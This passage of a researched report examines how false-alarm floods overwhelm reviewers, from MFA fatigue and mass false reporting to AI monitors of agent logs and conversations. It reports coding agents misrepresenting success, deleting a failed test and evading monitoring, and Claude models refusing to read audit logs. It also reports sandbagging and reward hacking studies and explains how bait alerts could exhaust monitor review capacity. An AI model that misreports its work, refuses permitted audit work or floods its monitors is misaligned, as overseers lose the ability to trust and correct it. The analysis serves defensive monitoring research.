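Attackers also flood ordinary employees, and these attacks are much better documented. Uber's *Security update* (2022) describes a break-in by an attacker who had probably bought a contractor's password. Uber also required the contractor to approve each login. The attacker kept trying to log in, which sent the contractor a new request each time, until the contractor accepted one. According to the trade publication Dark Reading, the attacker had also contacted the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as technical support, and told them to accept.

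Each of these requests correctly indicated that somebody was trying to log in, so they were not false alarms. The attack worked because refusing a request only led to another, while accepting one ended the interruptions and let the attacker in. As with repeated attempts at evasion, a small chance of success on each request adds up, and tiredness or a convincing message would raise that chance. It is unclear how much the repetition and the WhatsApp message each contributed at Uber.

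Email bombing floods a person's inbox. In a case Strunk (2025) describes in *CSIRT warns*, an attacker signed an employee up for hundreds of newsletters, and over 2,000 emails arrived within a short time. Someone posing as IT support then contacted the employee on Microsoft Teams. Each newsletter probably passed spam filters because it looked legitimate, and the flood gave the employee a real problem that made a call from IT support plausible. A flood like this could also bury a bank's warning about a fraudulent payment, but in recent cases it mainly serves as a pretext for the call.

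Microsoft first reported this pattern in May 2024. Sophos' *A familiar playbook with a twist* reports more than 15 incidents involving two groups of attackers between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, and over 55 attempts found in later searches. The attackers try to persuade the employee to give them remote access to the computer, and some then install ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays.

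The technique was still common in 2026. eSentire's *Increase in Email Bombing and IT Impersonation Campaigns* reports a large rise from 2024 to 2025 and a success rate of 72% in the attacks the company identified. That rate is probably too high for attempts in general, because an employee who hangs up on the caller may never report the call. SQ Magazine describes research by Google and its security company Mandiant on a group that has used the technique since late December 2025. Black Hills Information Security's *Free Tenants, Fake Help Desks* follows one attacker who used it against the same organization for about eight weeks in mid-2026, changing methods as defenders blocked one internet domain after another.

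Fake support calls can occur without an email flood, so the number of calls doesn't show how many floods there were. Demboski's *Chaos in Teams vishing* reports a sharp increase in such calls from January 2026, which better detection may partly explain. It describes a campaign in which attackers contacted dozens of North American organizations through Teams chats and calls. In one case, they deployed ransomware less than 17 hours after first gaining access. Attackers can also succeed through persistence without a high volume of messages. In a November 2025 case described in Microsoft's *Help on the line* (2026), two employees resisted a fake support caller before a third gave in.

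### How often attackers flood alert queues

Security companies have counted dozens of email-bombing attacks, but there seems to be no public count of deliberate floods against security teams' own alert queues. The evidence that such floods work comes from laboratory tests and a hacking contest. The FBI warned about Stick before its author had released it. Patton and colleagues found it hard to tell whether anyone was already using squealing against real targets.

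Floods may be rare. An intruder who can evade a sensor quietly has little reason to set off thousands of alarms and alert the defender. An attacker also gains more directly from flooding an employee, who can let them in, than from flooding an analyst, which only provides cover.

But security teams could also be failing to recognize the attacks. Target conditioning looks like false positives from a badly tuned signature, and if it succeeds, nobody investigates the intrusion that follows. The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence that large, obvious floods are uncommon, but only weak evidence about quieter attacks. Teams could collect better evidence by recording, whenever they silence a noisy alarm, whether an outsider could have triggered it on purpose.

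## Mass false reporting in content moderation

There is little public evidence that anyone deliberately floods security teams' alert queues, but social media companies have caught groups trying something similar with the report button. Any user can flag a post, and moderators review these reports alongside alerts from the platform's own classifiers.

### How a report differs from a classifier alert

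False reporting takes no technical skill. The reporter picks somebody else's post, which can be harmless, chooses an accusation from a menu and submits it. Setting off a classifier is harder because the attacker has to find or make content that scores above the threshold.

A report also appears to be a human judgement. If 1,000 people report a post, they all seem to have read it and independently found it harmful, even if they are following one organizer's instructions. Steinberg and Gal's robots seem to have made a similar mistake with the warnings from a single loudspeaker.

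False reporters may also be able to influence how soon a moderator sees the post. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) explains that software puts severe, fast-spreading and probably violating content at the front of the review queue, and gives terrorism and suicide as examples of severe content. If the software bases severity on the accusation without checking it, a false reporter can move a post forward by alleging a serious violation. If it treats many reports as a sign of a probable violation, a false reporter can also move the post forward by recruiting friends to report it.

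Repeated reports can get a harmless post removed even when moderators are careful. Suppose moderators wrongly remove 2% of the harmless posts they review, and each report leads to an independent review. After 100 reports, the post has an 87% chance of having been removed. The chance grows with each report, just as an evader's chance of success grows with each attempt.

### Campaigns to silence people

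In early 2021, Meta began developing a policy against mass reporting, in which groups coordinate false reports to get people or posts wrongly removed. That July, the company removed E47, a Vietnamese Facebook group that organized its members to report posts they didn't like, according to VOI's *Facebook Removes Network Of Accounts Used To Report Posts From Anti-government Activists*.

In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a second Vietnamese network. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes how the network falsely reported activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government, submitting hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against its targets. It relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so a search for fake accounts alone would probably have missed much of it.

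The largest false-reporting network with a published size was Indonesian. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) describes about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages that the company removed in the second quarter of 2022. The network's members accused people, mostly in Indonesia's Wahhabi Muslim community, of hate speech, terrorism, bullying and impersonation. Sometimes they created a fake account in a real person's name and used it to report the real person as the impostor. A moderator who compares the two accounts will find real impersonation and has to work out which account is fake.

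The cases show that organized groups think false reporting is worth the effort. Neither announcement gives the number of posts or accounts that Facebook wrongly removed because of these reports, so the cases do not show how often false reporting works.

Bursztein calls similar attacks on Google "feedback weaponization." In 2017, users of the message board 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. He also shows a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. Attackers may want to hurt a competitor, take revenge or cover their own tracks.

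Attackers can also frame users by artificially boosting their content. Bursztein reports many cases in which attackers did this to legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get Google to penalize innocent users. A photo with hundreds of fake likes may therefore belong to someone who never bought any.

### Abusive copyright notices

Copyright notices give a false reporter more leverage because the law encourages platforms to act on them. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a company that hosts other people's content can avoid liability for infringement if it promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice. The person who posted the material can object, but the host then normally waits at least ten business days before restoring it. A false notice can therefore keep an article offline for two weeks, which may be long enough to serve the reporter's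 purpose if the article is about an election or a product launch.

On Facebook, about 35% of the intellectual property notices that EU users submitted in the first half of 2025 led to a removal, compared with about 15% of other legal notices. Rights holders may submit more accurate notices, so the difference doesn't prove that Facebook is too quick to accept theirs.

Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) reports that abuse of the DMCA system continued in the second half of 2025. The company, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, also says that bad actors are increasingly using AI to exploit both the DMCA and the EU's Digital Services Act. AI could presumably help by writing many plausible notices, each worded differently.

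People cannot closely read every notice sent to the largest platforms. Google's *EU DSA Report* shows that the company removed about 2.4 billion web addresses from its search results over intellectual property in the first half of 2025, or about 13 million a day. Automated systems set aside requests about pages that aren't in Google's search index. They also process some notices without human review, mostly copyright notices from submitters with a track record. This is sensible at such a scale, but it makes a trusted submitter's account valuable to an attacker.

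Google also lowers the search ranking of sites that receive many valid copyright notices. Counting only valid notices protects innocent sites as long as Google can recognize the false ones. If Google accepts a false notice, it can remove a page and also count the notice against the whole site.

### One target or the whole queue

The Vietnamese and Indonesian networks tried to silence particular people. False reports could also swamp the moderators, as an alert flood does.

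These two attacks need different reports. An attacker trying to silence someone would send many reports about that person, and a false report succeeds only if the platform believes it. To swamp the queue, an attacker would instead report many different posts, and the attack works even if moderators reject every report.

Facebook received about 654,000 legal notices from EU users in the first half of 2025, or 3,600 a day. It says people review every notice except duplicates, which automatically get the same decision as the original. A thousand notices about one post would need only one review, but 900 people who each reported four posts that no one else had reported would double the day's work. The Indonesian network probably had enough members to do this, though the campaign Meta describes targeted people rather than the review queue.

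### Discounting bad reports

Handling duplicate reports together also protects the target. In the example with a 2% error rate, 100 reports about one post lead to one review, so the chance of a wrongful removal stays at 2% instead of rising to 87%. Attackers can get around this by reporting 100 different posts by the same person, which raises the chance of at least one wrongful removal back to 87%. A platform that suspends people after several removals should also check whether the reports came from the same group.

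Facebook says it copies the first decision to avoid conflicting ones, but this also copies mistakes. If the first moderator doesn't understand a coded insult and leaves the post up, later reports from people who do understand it may not be reviewed afresh.

Bursztein's main advice is that report counts should not directly trigger penalties. A platform should first assess whether the feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence. A hundred reports can justify reviewing a post without justifying its removal. This makes it harder to silence someone with false reports but doesn't shorten the queue, since each reported post still needs a review.

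Platforms can also give more weight to reporters who have been right before. The Digital Services Act formalizes this by having national regulators designate expert organizations as "trusted flaggers", whose notices platforms must prioritize. Facebook removed content after 79% of the trusted flagger notices it listed for the first half of 2025, compared with 19% of notices from ordinary users. The 79% excludes another 339 trusted flagger notices that Meta couldn't assign to either Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to a removal. If they all concerned Facebook, the rate would be 43%.

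Trusted flaggers are also too few to replace ordinary users. Facebook listed only 401 notices from them. Most people who report something will never have a track record, so someone reporting abuse for the first time looks much like an attacker with a new account.

### Suspending people who send unfounded notices

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who often post manifestly illegal content, and to stop processing notices and complaints from people who often submit manifestly unfounded ones. In both cases, the platform must give a warning first, and the suspension may last only for a reasonable time.

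The platform must judge each case individually, considering how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of all their notices these were, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, what the person intended. Considering the share as well as the number protects organizations that send many notices and sometimes make mistakes.

The word "manifestly" matters because most honest reporters will have notices rejected. If each notice to Facebook independently had the average 19% chance of success, about 12% of people who sent ten would have all ten rejected. Suspending people after ten rejections would therefore block many honest reporters.

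However, the rule is poorly suited to mass reporting. If 2,800 accounts each send one false notice about the same person, none of them has done so "frequently". Article 23 also covers only notices about illegal content and complaints about moderation decisions, whereas Facebook users can report a post for breaking the company's own rules through a separate process.

Platforms have to publish how often they suspend people under Article 23, but how much they use the rule remains unclear. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the first systematic check of the reports that eight large platforms published in a new standard format, covering the second half of 2025. It compares how many moderation actions each platform attributed to users' legal notices in its own report and in the EU's public database, but suspensions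 are not among its five main measures.

| Platform | Actions in the platform's report | Actions in the EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 155,213 | 186,213 |
| LinkedIn | 484 | 24,570 |
| Snapchat | 2,961 | 1,755,538 |
| X | 388,095 | None |

The two numbers should be about the same. When platforms' own figures conflict on something this basic, their suspension counts need careful checking before anyone compares them.

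### How AI-written reports overwhelmed curl

Reports can also overwhelm reviewers when nobody intends them to. The developers of curl, a free program for transferring data, estimate that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. From April 2019, the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security vulnerabilities. By July 2025, curl's founder and lead developer was complaining in *Death by a thousand slops* that AI-written junk reports were exhausting the team (Stenberg, 2025).

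Generating a junk report with AI takes little effort, but somebody who knows the code has to show that the report is wrong. The Linux news site LWN describes how Stenberg tried to stop these reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned reporters, but they could return the next day with new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

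*The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) announced on January 26, 2026 that the program would end on January 31. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the rewards for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The people filing reports wanted money, and exhausting the team was a side effect. Each had the same incentive to send as many reports as possible, so no one needed to organize them.

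Reports then fell substantially. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg notes that the fall may have had another cause, because curl had also moved its reporting from the platform HackerOne to GitHub. The project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. Stenberg wanted a system that could limit how many reports each person sends and set a minimum account age. He also expected to need some measure of reporters' past behavior, including on other projects.

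In April 2026, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk had stopped, but that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all involved AI, and most were now very good. About 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and more of the others identified ordinary bugs. Better AI tools probably explain much of the change, so it's hard to tell how much ending the rewards helped.

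Although the reports had improved, Stenberg described unprecedented pressure on the team in a later post. He put the rate at more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. At that rate, the team would confirm roughly one vulnerability a week. A false report takes time to disprove, but a real one also needs a patch, an investigation of when the flaw appeared and a detailed public advisory. A higher share of real reports can therefore mean more work per report.

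Stenberg argued that the team could not ignore AI-written reports because many of them were true. Instead, the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. Stenberg thought this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers recovered and no emergency occurred, although he conceded that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything. In October, curl prepared a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the first high-severity one since 2023. A pause is reasonable for a small team close to exhaustion, but it also delays every true report.

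### Protecting true reports

Social media platforms also miss valid reports when they discount reports. Facebook lets people appeal when it rejects their report. In the first half of 2025, it received about 6,300 such appeals over legal claims in the EU and removed content after about 2,700 of them, or 43%. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate for all rejected reports should be much lower. Still, a platform that counted every rejection against the reporter would punish many people who were right.

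Ordinary users may already struggle to get their reports reviewed. In tests described in INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content that the monitoring group digiQ flagged through special channels for experts. When digiQ used the ordinary process for legal notices, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess them. Meta reports a median of 9.2 hours for acting on such notices, but that figure covers every kind of illegal content and measures the time to Facebook's first action.

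It is also hard to tell a malicious campaign from many people honestly objecting. If a politician posts something hateful and an advocacy group asks its members to report it, the platform will receive a sudden wave of similar reports from connected accounts. A campaign against an activist can look the same. The motives may also overlap, since some people who gave CNN's app one star presumably did dislike CNN.

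Meta's investigators examine mass-reporting networks by hand and try to limit each removal to avoid silencing innocent users. The company planned to add automated detection once it understood the tactics better. The content of the reported post is the best evidence of whether a report is valid, because coordinated reports can still be accurate.

Heavily discounting reports would also help people who evade the classifiers. Members of the Indonesian network, for example, replaced letters with numbers when they posted about their targets. Coded spelling has to stay readable to its intended audience, so other people can often decode it and report the post. False reporters don't face this constraint because they don't have to change the target's post.

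Platforms need those reports because their classifiers miss a lot of harmful posts. Facebook reports that its automated moderation has a precision of 96% but a true positive rate of only 52%, according to figures collected by Trujillo and colleagues. Facebook calculated these figures itself, and they may not reflect everything harmful on the site. But if they are even roughly right, user reports are an important way to catch posts that the classifier misses.

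## The false-alarm load AI monitors carry without an attacker

A false-alarm attack adds to the alerts that reviewers already receive on an ordinary day. How much damage it does depends on their spare capacity, which is whatever review capacity the ordinary alerts leave over. With *R* for review capacity, *N* for the number of items a day and the other symbols as before:

spare capacity = *R* − *N* × (*b* × *TPR* + (1 − *b*) × *FPR*)

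In the chatbot example, spare review capacity was 1,200 − 1,090, or about 110 alerts a day. If this number is negative, reviewers are already leaving alerts unread, and every bait alert they open takes the place of another alert.

Companies seldom publish how many alerts their reviewers can handle. But they and outside researchers do publish error rates, which allow a rough estimate of the false-alarm load when no one is attacking.

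### AI auditors reading agent logs

After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the independent evaluator METR had to work out what the agents had done. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and a message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to do much of the reading and warned that the models were often unreliable.

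Hall and Thompson then used MALT, a collection of logs in which leading models attempt METR's test tasks, to test how well AI models do this work. In 2025, human reviewers had labelled some of these logs for misbehavior. Five auditor models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because somebody had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited that instruction out of the model's reasoning.

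At a false positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, evidently a news report on the same study, puts the detection rates at about 98% for reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 correct detections, a precision of 40%.

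The ratio of false alarms to correct flags depends on how common misconduct is as well as on the auditor. An auditor that flags 98% of logs with reward hacking and 5% of harmless logs will raise about three false alarms for every two correct flags if about 3.3% of logs contain reward hacking. If it flags 3% of harmless logs instead, the ratio is the same when 2% of logs contain reward hacking.

Shares of this size are plausible for some kinds of misconduct. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of sessions contained severe cases of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it failed to convert.

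If 2% of 100,000 logs contained misconduct, a monitor that caught 98% of those logs and had a 5% false positive rate would send reviewers 1,960 real cases and 4,900 false alarms. If only one log in a thousand contained misconduct, the same monitor would raise about 51 false alarms for each real case.

If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per alert, checking the 5,000 alerts in the news report's ratio would take 1,250 hours, including 750 hours on false alarms. Fifteen minutes is probably too little for a transcript as long as those from the Hugging Face incident. AI can do some of the checking, but METR's spending works out at about $300 per transcript. METR's investigation was detailed and also had to deal with the message board, so routine checks should cost much less.

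Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. This makes sense, because an estimate can allow for false alarms without anyone identifying them. If auditors flag a share *f* of all logs, the share with misconduct is:

*b* = (*f* − *FPR*) / (*TPR* − *FPR*)

If auditors flag 6.86% of logs for reward hacking, their error rates imply that 2% of logs actually contain it. This estimate will be too high if an attacker plants harmless logs that set off the auditors, because the false positive rate will then be higher than the one in the formula.

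Hall and Thompson also tried to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, but both refused to read the logs. Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5's classifiers a larger safety margin than those of earlier models, so they block more harmless requests. It's unclear whether that margin caused Fable 5's refusal. Either way, a safeguard that stops a model from reading evidence of misconduct leaves more work for other reviewers.

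### People as the second stage

Sending alerts to people helps only if people can tell which ones are real. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors carried out 104 audits of 22 research project transcripts, 12 of which contained planted sabotage. They raised a flag in 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged transcripts (a 55% true positive rate) and in 17 of the 49 audits of harmless ones (a 35% false positive rate). The paper calculates that if 1% of transcripts contained sabotage, only 1.6% of the auditors' flags would be correct.

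The researchers call this an illustration rather than a forecast. They told the auditors to start from a 50% chance of sabotage, and people who expect sabotage to be rare might flag much less. Some incorrect flags could be useful, since an auditor looking for sabotage may find an ordinary bug.

Suppose reviewers with the same error rates checked the AI auditors' 2,000 real catches and 3,000 false alarms. They would keep about 1,090 of the real catches and 1,040 of the false alarms. Precision would rise from 40% to 51%, but the reviewers would dismiss nearly half of the misconduct the AI found. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for reward hacking, which can be as blatant as an agent rewriting the function that grades it, whereas the saboteurs supplied competing explanations for what had gone wrong. Still, if a team often misjudges the alerts it opens, counting those alerts overstates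 its review capacity.

Honest failure is one source of false alarms in agent logs, because an agent that tries hard and fails can look like one that cheats. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports that a more capable language model was better at telling the two apart. The study counted every attempt to cheat as a positive, even if it did not raise the agent's score, because a monitor's job is to flag the attempt. To meet the main standard, a monitor had to wrongly flag at most 20% of honest failures and satisfy other conditions.

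The researchers set that 20% as a limit rather than measuring it. Even a monitor that met it could raise 2,000 false alarms on a day when agents honestly failed 10,000 times. A broken tool or a batch of unusually hard tasks could therefore make false alarms jump, so a jump alone doesn't show that somebody is attacking the monitor.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic's self-assessment method monitors conversations with people instead of agent logs from a test. After each response, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and its answer is short.

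The flag marks a conversation as potentially harmful, and the priority score helps reviewers decide which flagged conversations to read first. Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false positive rate was 1%, or 10,000 false alerts per million harmless conversations.

Here too, the share of alerts that are real depends on the base rate. The table applies the 78% and 1% rates to a million conversations.

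| Share of conversations that are harmful | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 78 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 780 | about 9,990 | 7% |
| 1% | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |

Anthropic's reviewers don't necessarily face this load. Researchers often fix the false positive rate at a round number to compare monitors, and an operator can choose a different threshold. The false positives are also defined by the stronger classifier's labels, so if Claude correctly flags a conversation that the classifier missed, it counts as a false positive. This may well happen, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

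A good priority score lets a team cope with more alerts than it can read. With the alerts in the first row of the table, a team that can review 1,200 a day would see only about 9 of the 78 real ones if it picked at random. If the score put all the real alerts and one in twenty of the false ones in a high-priority group, that group would have about 580 alerts. The team could read them all and have room for about 620 more.

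An attacker's 620 bait conversations would use up all the spare capacity if they earned high scores, but would achieve almost nothing if they earned low ones, because they would stay at the bottom of the queue. They might not be noticeable in the total number of alerts, since 620 is about 6% of the ordinary number of false alerts. It would therefore be useful to know how often harmless conversations get high scores, as well as how often Claude flags them.

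### OpenAI's classifier of abuse images

In November 2026, OpenAI released a free classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images, including images not previously identified. The accompanying model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers offline tests, an online evaluation and trials by partners. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that such openness is rare in this field. They argue that organizations need performance figures to set thresholds and decide when to involve human reviewers.

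Precision depends on the base rate, so it can be far lower in live use than in a test. If a classifier flags 85% of abusive images and 0.1% of harmless ones, over 99% of its flags will be correct in a test where half the images are abusive. If only one in 10,000 live uploads is abusive, about 8% of its flags will be correct.

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the new classifier would find about as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags. It also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first estimate because finding the same number of abusive images with about half the flags roughly doubles precision.

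The comparison suggests that at least about 48% of the old tool's flags were false, because the new tool found about as much abuse with that many fewer flags. It doesn't show the precision itself, which could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 77%.

Comparing versions of a classifier at roughly the same detection rate is a sensible way to choose which to launch, because any classifier can produce fewer alerts by missing more. A 48% cut in flags also frees almost half of the reviewers' time, which would help them handle a flood of false alarms, unless the operator cuts the review team by the same proportion.

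Two companies that tested the classifier early reported results from their own reviews. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Less confident flags, which the 72% leaves out, are probably wrong more often. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The classifier's precision there may be higher than 25%, because a company may have reasons not to ban someone whose image was correctly flagged.

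Each organization that uses the classifier has to review the flagged images itself. OpenAI approves only organizations that can do this and pass on what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US nonprofit, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST offers free software for both tasks, but an organization still needs people to look at the images. A small one may have only a few suitable reviewers and so very little spare capacity.

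Reviewers' mental health is a limit as well as their time, since repeated exposure to traumatic images can harm it. False alarms do less of this harm if the images are innocuous, but an attacker could choose images that are legal and still disturbing. An operator also can't easily bring in temporary staff to clear a backlog of images that are illegal to possess in most countries.

Raising the threshold would shorten the queue, but the classifier already misses abusive images of some racial groups much more often than others. Its main signal flagged 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that this gap could leave Black children less protected. If many of the images just above the threshold show Black children, raising it would widen the gap.

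OpenAI also introduced warnings in ChatGPT for people who appear to be looking for abusive material. Along with the warning, it removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours. A false alarm therefore mainly burdens the user rather than a reviewer. More reviewers would help only if they could lift a mistaken pause quickly.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

It would be wrong to rank these monitors by their error rates, because the rates measure different things.

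| What is monitored | Published rate | How the truth was judged | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents' logs from test tasks, read by AI auditors | 5% false positive rate; 40% precision in the news report | Human labels, with mostly artificial sandbagging | People, if an operator used the auditors |
| Transcripts of AI safety research, read by people | 35% false positive rate | Researchers knew which transcripts contained planted sabotage | The auditors themselves |
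| Conversations with Claude, assessed by Claude | 1% false positive rate | A stronger classifier | People, guided by a priority score |
| Images checked by OpenAI's classifier at fal | 72% of high-confidence flags confirmed | fal's reviewers | Staff at the organization using the classifier |

The figure from fal is a precision, which does not determine the false positive rate. If fal's reviewers receive 1,000 high-confidence flags, they will fail to confirm about 280, and those 280 could come from 10,000 harmless images or from 10 million. The refusal rate of Anthropic's latest Constitutional Classifiers, 0.05% of real traffic, is not a false positive rate either, because it includes correct refusals.

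The work each alert requires varies just as much. A reviewer may judge an image in seconds but need hours for a long agent log. At ten seconds an image, 10,000 image alerts would take about 28 hours. At 15 minutes a log, the same number of log alerts would take 2,500 hours. An operator with the lower false positive rate could still have the more overworked reviewers.

None of these figures comes from a test in which someone deliberately tried to flood the monitor. An ordinary false positive rate measures how often a monitor flags harmless content that wasn't designed to trigger it, but an attacker can choose content that triggers it nearly every time. If the false positive rate is 1% and every bait conversation triggers an alert, an attacker could double the number of false alerts by adding 1% to the traffic.

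## How reviewers and institutions respond to false alarms

False alerts can lead to missed harm in three ways. Reviewers may never open a real alert, they may open it and wrongly dismiss it, or the operator may make the monitor less sensitive or switch part of it off. Hiring more reviewers helps with the first problem but does little for the other two.

At least two of these failures occurred in 2013, when thieves stole customers' card data from the US retailer Target. According to *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector a few months earlier. The detector spotted the thieves' malware, and a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function. Alahmadi and colleagues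 suspect, but can't show, that the Minneapolis team was skeptical of the alarm.

### Alerts nobody opens

Hospitals have studied how people respond to false alarms for longer than AI companies have. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 mainly positive and 4 mixed, though the counts don't show how large the effects were. Some staff ignored alarms, some made worse clinical decisions when the data was noisy, and some deliberately turned alarms off.

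*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* describes an experiment with 30 care providers. Half worked with the default alarm thresholds and half with thresholds adjusted to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. Across both groups, people with a heavier workload responded to a smaller share. The second group's higher response rate suggests that false alarms take attention away from real ones, though that group didn't necessarily answer more alarms in total.

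Security teams may receive far more alerts than they can read. Yang, Iyer and Wang (2024) analyzed 115 million network alerts that one security operations center, the team that monitors an organization's systems, had logged over four years. That is about 79,000 alerts a day, which would take about 1,300 hours to review at a minute each. The organization knew of 11 successful attacks in the same period. A few hundred bait alerts a day would hardly change that total, so an attacker would need bait that looked urgent enough to displace the alerts analysts read.

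### Alerts opened but misjudged

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centers and interviewed 21 people at seven centers. Of the survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools often reported security events that hadn't happened, and 2 disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, and 4 did not. The researchers recruited people through senior managers, so the sample was not random. They did not measure a false positive rate, although the paper's title suggests one.

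In the interviews, analysts used "false positive" to mean two things. Sometimes they meant an alert raised when nothing relevant to security had happened. More often, they meant a "benign trigger", where the tool correctly detected something the organization has decided to accept, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system needs. This may help explain why an earlier study found that security staff did not consider false positives a major problem.

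Benign triggers are useful to an attacker because analysts have good reason to dismiss them. Attackers can create more of them through the target conditioning that Patton and colleagues described. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts start with the tools they trust, so they may review a discredited tool's alerts last. Some centers judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals.

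People also overlook things simply because they are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect, and that it has proved hard to reduce. Targets make up well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

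When targets are rare, people in effect raise their threshold for reporting one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that correct detections and false alarms both fall, and people decide more quickly that nothing is there. The auditors of AI research transcripts expected sabotage half the time, so they would probably catch less of it in ordinary work, where sabotage is rarer.

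Searching an image isn't the same as reading an alert, but *Hacking The Human* found a similar effect with email. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The researchers call this a paradox of automation, because a filter that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. They also considered whether someone could deliberately create these conditions to attack the person instead of the software.

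An attacker could use bait alerts to lower the share of alerts that are real, though how many more real alerts reviewers would miss depends on the queue. Suppose a team receives 24 alerts a day, half of them real, and can review 1,200. An attacker who adds 1,176 bait alerts cuts the real share from 50% to 1%. The team can still review every alert, but at the error rates in Wolfe's experiment it would miss about four of the 12 real ones instead of one.

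The chatbot service from the earlier examples is different because only 8% of its 1,090 alerts are real before the attack. An attacker would need about 7,900 bait alerts to cut that to 1%. The team could then open only 1,200 of the 9,000 alerts, chosen at random, and would leave 78 of the 90 real ones unread. Misjudging three or four of the 12 real alerts it did open would add little to the damage.

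### Do people stop believing alarms?

The cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust caused by false alarms. It differs from the rare-target effect, which can occur even if nobody has lost trust in the monitor. Axelsson relied on the cry-wolf effect when he predicted that a security officer would learn to ignore three alarms a day. Evidence for the cry-wolf effect is mixed, and much of the best evidence comes from tornado warnings.

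About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false. Meteorologists call this share the false alarm ratio. It equals one minus precision, so it differs from the false positive rate.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across US regions from 1986 to 2004, controlling for other factors that affect casualties. They estimated that tornadoes caused 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. They counted casualties but did not observe whether people had ignored warnings.

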